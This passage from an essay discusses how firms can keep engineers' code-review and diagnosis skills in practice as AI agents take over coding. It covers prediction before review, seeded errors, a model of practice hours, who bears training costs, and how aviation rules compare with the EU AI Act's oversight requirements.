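The firm could use its past failures as practice exercises. An engineer would get the code as it was just before an outage, along with the logs, and try to find the cause. The firm already knows the cause, so it can score the attempt and explain what the engineer missed.

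An organization could save money by retraining only the people who need it. Schildt and colleagues suggest this for surgeons, who would take a standard test at fixed intervals and get refresher training if they scored below a set level. A good score on such a test would show that an engineer still has the skill, but not that they use it in routine review.

### Answering before the AI does

Engineers can also get practice from the reviewing they already do. Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia School of Medicine, tells the AAMC that students should use their own brain before checking with AI. The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus gives practicing doctors the same advice.

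This could give people practice in making the judgment and an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The evidence is stronger for the second benefit. In Kunar's experiments, people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by making them choose an answer first. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs least, so few people may use the method if a firm makes it optional.

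Neither experiment measured skill months later. The method probably helps preserve skill, because people have to recall what they know instead of recognizing a plausible answer.

An engineer who wrote a full solution before every review would lose most of the time the agent saves. Predicting the result takes much less time. Before opening the refund change, the engineer could write down what the balance should be after a full refund, what should happen if a customer asks for the same refund twice, and which part of the code should handle it. If each prediction takes five minutes and the engineer reviews 25 changes a week, this adds up to about two hours a week.

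Writing a prediction before each change fails when reviewers treat it as a formality. A reviewer who writes "refund should work" every time learns nothing. Reviewers can also become attached to a wrong prediction and reject sound code, so when the code doesn't match the prediction, they should test it rather than reject it automatically.

### Asking for explanations

People seem to learn more when they ask an AI for explanations or hints than when they ask for finished work. The best evidence is the Turkish school trial of a chatbot that gave hints. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, suggests to the AAMC that medical AI tools should sometimes test or coach their users instead of just giving answers. Similarly, a coding agent could describe a symptom and let the engineer look for the cause before showing the fix.

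Using an AI's explanations to check its work is riskier, because an AI can explain a wrong answer convincingly, as the experiment with medical students showed. Tsim and colleagues also cite studies in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident.

Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks by what the learner can already do. The AI would do some tasks outright and help with others, while learners would do the rest with a human expert. But learners may be bad at this sorting. Tsim and colleagues describe a study in which 95% to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with virtual patients. A junior engineer may likewise believe they understand a refund change because the agent's account of it was easy to follow. It would be safer for a senior colleague to decide which tasks the junior should do without AI.

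The senior could also ask the junior to explain the change with the agent switched off. Tsim and colleagues mention a medical resident who had a flawless AI-written note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. A few questions will expose this kind of gap, but asking them takes two people's time.

### Seeded errors

Airports use a method called threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener reports the threat or lets it pass, the system reveals that it was fictional. This measures screeners' performance during routine work and lets them see threats more often.

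A software firm could plant faults in an agent's changes in the same way. Suppose an engineer catches 70 of 100 seeded errors. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09

The detection rate is therefore 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. If the engineer catches 60 of 100 the following year, the 10-point fall could be due to chance, because the margin for the difference between two such tests is about 13 points. With only 20 seeded errors, the margin for a single test is about 20 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes more than 300 seeded errors. A team could pool its results to spot a general decline sooner, but it wouldn't learn which engineers were declining. The team would also need to count false alarms.

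Planting faults may help people find real ones too, because feedback and more frequent faults both seem to reduce misses.

Wolfe's miss rates give a rough idea of what seeding errors could be worth. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of every 1,000 changes, and the firm adds 100 changes with seeded errors. About 10% of the changes the reviewer sees are now faulty, so the reviewer misses 16% of faults instead of 30%. On average, 1.6 real errors get through instead of 3. At 10 minutes each, the seeded changes take about 17 hours to review. At $100 an hour, the firm pays about $1,200 for each additional real error caught, half of what ordinary review cost per error in the earlier example. This estimate leaves out the cost of making the faults and handling extra false alarms, and it assumes that code reviewers miss errors at the same rates as people searching pictures.

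An agent can plant faults with little effort, but it may plant only the kinds that AI reviewers already find. Customers' complaints are a better source of faults to plant, because they describe errors that got past every check. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted faults by their style. If missing one hurts their pay, they have a strong reason to flag anything that looks odd, which makes them flag more work without making them better at telling faulty work from sound work.

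A seeded error in code is also more dangerous than a fictional bomb, because someone could release the faulty code. The review tool would have to automatically block the change and restore the correct version.

### How many hours of practice

The skill equation gives a rough estimate of how much execution an engineer needs. Suppose the engineer has 10 hours a week for coding work, spends x of them writing code by hand and supervises agents for the rest. If an hour of supervising teaches half as much as an hour of execution (ρ = 0.5), then

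practice input = x + 0.5 × (10 − x) = 5 + 0.5x

If γ = 0.3, study time is unchanged and there is no simulated practice, skill settles at ((5 + 0.5x) / 10)^0.7 times its level when the engineer wrote code for all 10 hours. The last column of the table assumes the engineer produces five times as much per hour by directing agents as by writing code.

| Skill held at | Hours of execution a week | Output lost |
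|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 80% | 4.5 | 36% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 58% |

Holding skill at 70% takes about 2 hours of execution a week, and holding it at 80% takes about 4.5. If skill faded faster, it would reach its new level sooner, but the hours needed would stay the same.

The estimate depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured. If ρ is 0.1, holding skill at 70% takes about 5.6 hours, but if it is 0.7, the engineer keeps 78% of their skill without writing any code.

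Better reviewing might therefore take less time than setting aside hours for execution. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 would hold skill at 70% with no execution. Reviewers might achieve this by predicting the result before opening each change, although the evidence doesn't show how much that would raise ρ.

In this model, maintaining skill takes more hours of simulated practice than of real execution. If simulation is worth 80% as much as real work, replacing an hour of supervising with an hour of simulation adds only 0.3 hours of practice input, compared with 0.5 for execution. Holding skill at 70% would then take about 3.4 hours of simulation a week. But the model leaves out the main advantage of a simulator, which is that an engineer can face several rare failures in one afternoon.

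The equation counts only total hours, so two hours every week count the same as 26 hours once a quarter. Memory research suggests that spreading practice out works better. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* describes benefits of spacing for remembering words and texts, and for learning skills such as video games. People forget less between frequent sessions, and recalling partly forgotten material seems to strengthen the memory. If spacing made each hour of execution 25% more effective, the engineer would need about 1.3 hours a week instead of 2 to stay at 70%.

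Sessions can also be too short. An engineer may need half an hour just to remember how the billing service fits together, so two hours once a week would probably work better than 24 minutes a day.

Firms can also save time by letting some skills lapse. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open an abdomen if something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, surgeons became able to handle many of those complications without open surgery. Chehade concludes that medicine will also find solutions to AI's effects if people work on them.

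The example supports dropping a skill once something else can reliably replace it. But before surgery reached that point, a patient with a complication still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. Engineers likewise shouldn't stop practicing diagnosis just because agents will probably need less help with it someday.

### Who pays for practice

Suppose practice costs a firm $8,000 per engineer a year, which is 1.6 hours of lost output a week at $100 an hour for 50 weeks. In return, the engineer catches errors the following year that would have cost $12,000. Practice is worthwhile if the engineer stays. But if there is a 40% chance that the engineer leaves first, the expected benefit falls to $7,200, and the firm loses $800 on average. The next employer gets the skill without paying for the practice, and can use some of the savings to offer a higher salary.

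The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that workers would pay for training that is useful to many employers by accepting lower wages while they learn. Senior engineers might do this, or practice in their own time. This is harder for graduates with debts, who also have the most to learn.

Engineers also have little reason to pay for a skill that employers cannot see. A recognized test of oversight skill would help engineers who practice earn more. But rival firms could use the results to decide whom to hire, so a firm that paid for the practice would run a greater risk of losing the engineers it trained.

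Many engineers seem to want more help with reviewing AI-generated code than they get. When Stolze and Strässle surveyed 50 computer science alumni in late 2025, 23 wanted support with review standards. The sample was small and most respondents were senior, so the survey is weak evidence of what juniors need.

Even a firm whose engineers never leave may spend too little on practice if customers bear most of the cost of its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their AI causes. They also want governments to widen access to simulated practice, which would help people whose employers won't pay for it. Liability works less well for harm that nobody can trace, because a customer who never notices a missing refund, for example, won't sue over it.

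### Rules in aviation and the EU

Mandatory checks deal with part of this problem in aviation. A US airline may not use a pilot who lacks the required landings and checks, so it can't undercut its rivals by skipping them. It can still hire pilots another airline has trained, but it must then keep up their skills itself.

The EU's AI Act takes a looser approach. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

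Neither duty applies yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that is part of products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

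| | US airline pilots | Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who must ensure competence | The airline | The organization using the AI |
| Recent hands-on work | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | No set amount |
| Regular testing | For captains, a check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every six | No set test or interval |
| In force | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

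Suppose a company appoints an experienced recruiter to oversee an AI that ranks job applicants. The recruiter was good at judging applications five years ago but has not assessed one without AI since. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but it doesn't specify how recently the recruiter must have practiced without AI or how the company should check their competence. Regulators and courts may fill in those details.

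The AI Act's looseness is partly justified. Aviation regulators know what a pilot has to do when the automation fails and can test it in a simulator, whereas the Act covers dozens of occupations. Requiring three unaided decisions every 90 days might be far too little for a recruiter and pointless for someone overseeing a power grid. Regulators could still require organizations to test their overseers regularly with seeded errors and leave the details to each field.

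Such a rule would not cover most coding agents, because writing ordinary business software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The firm with the billing service would still have to decide for itself whether to keep its engineers in practice.
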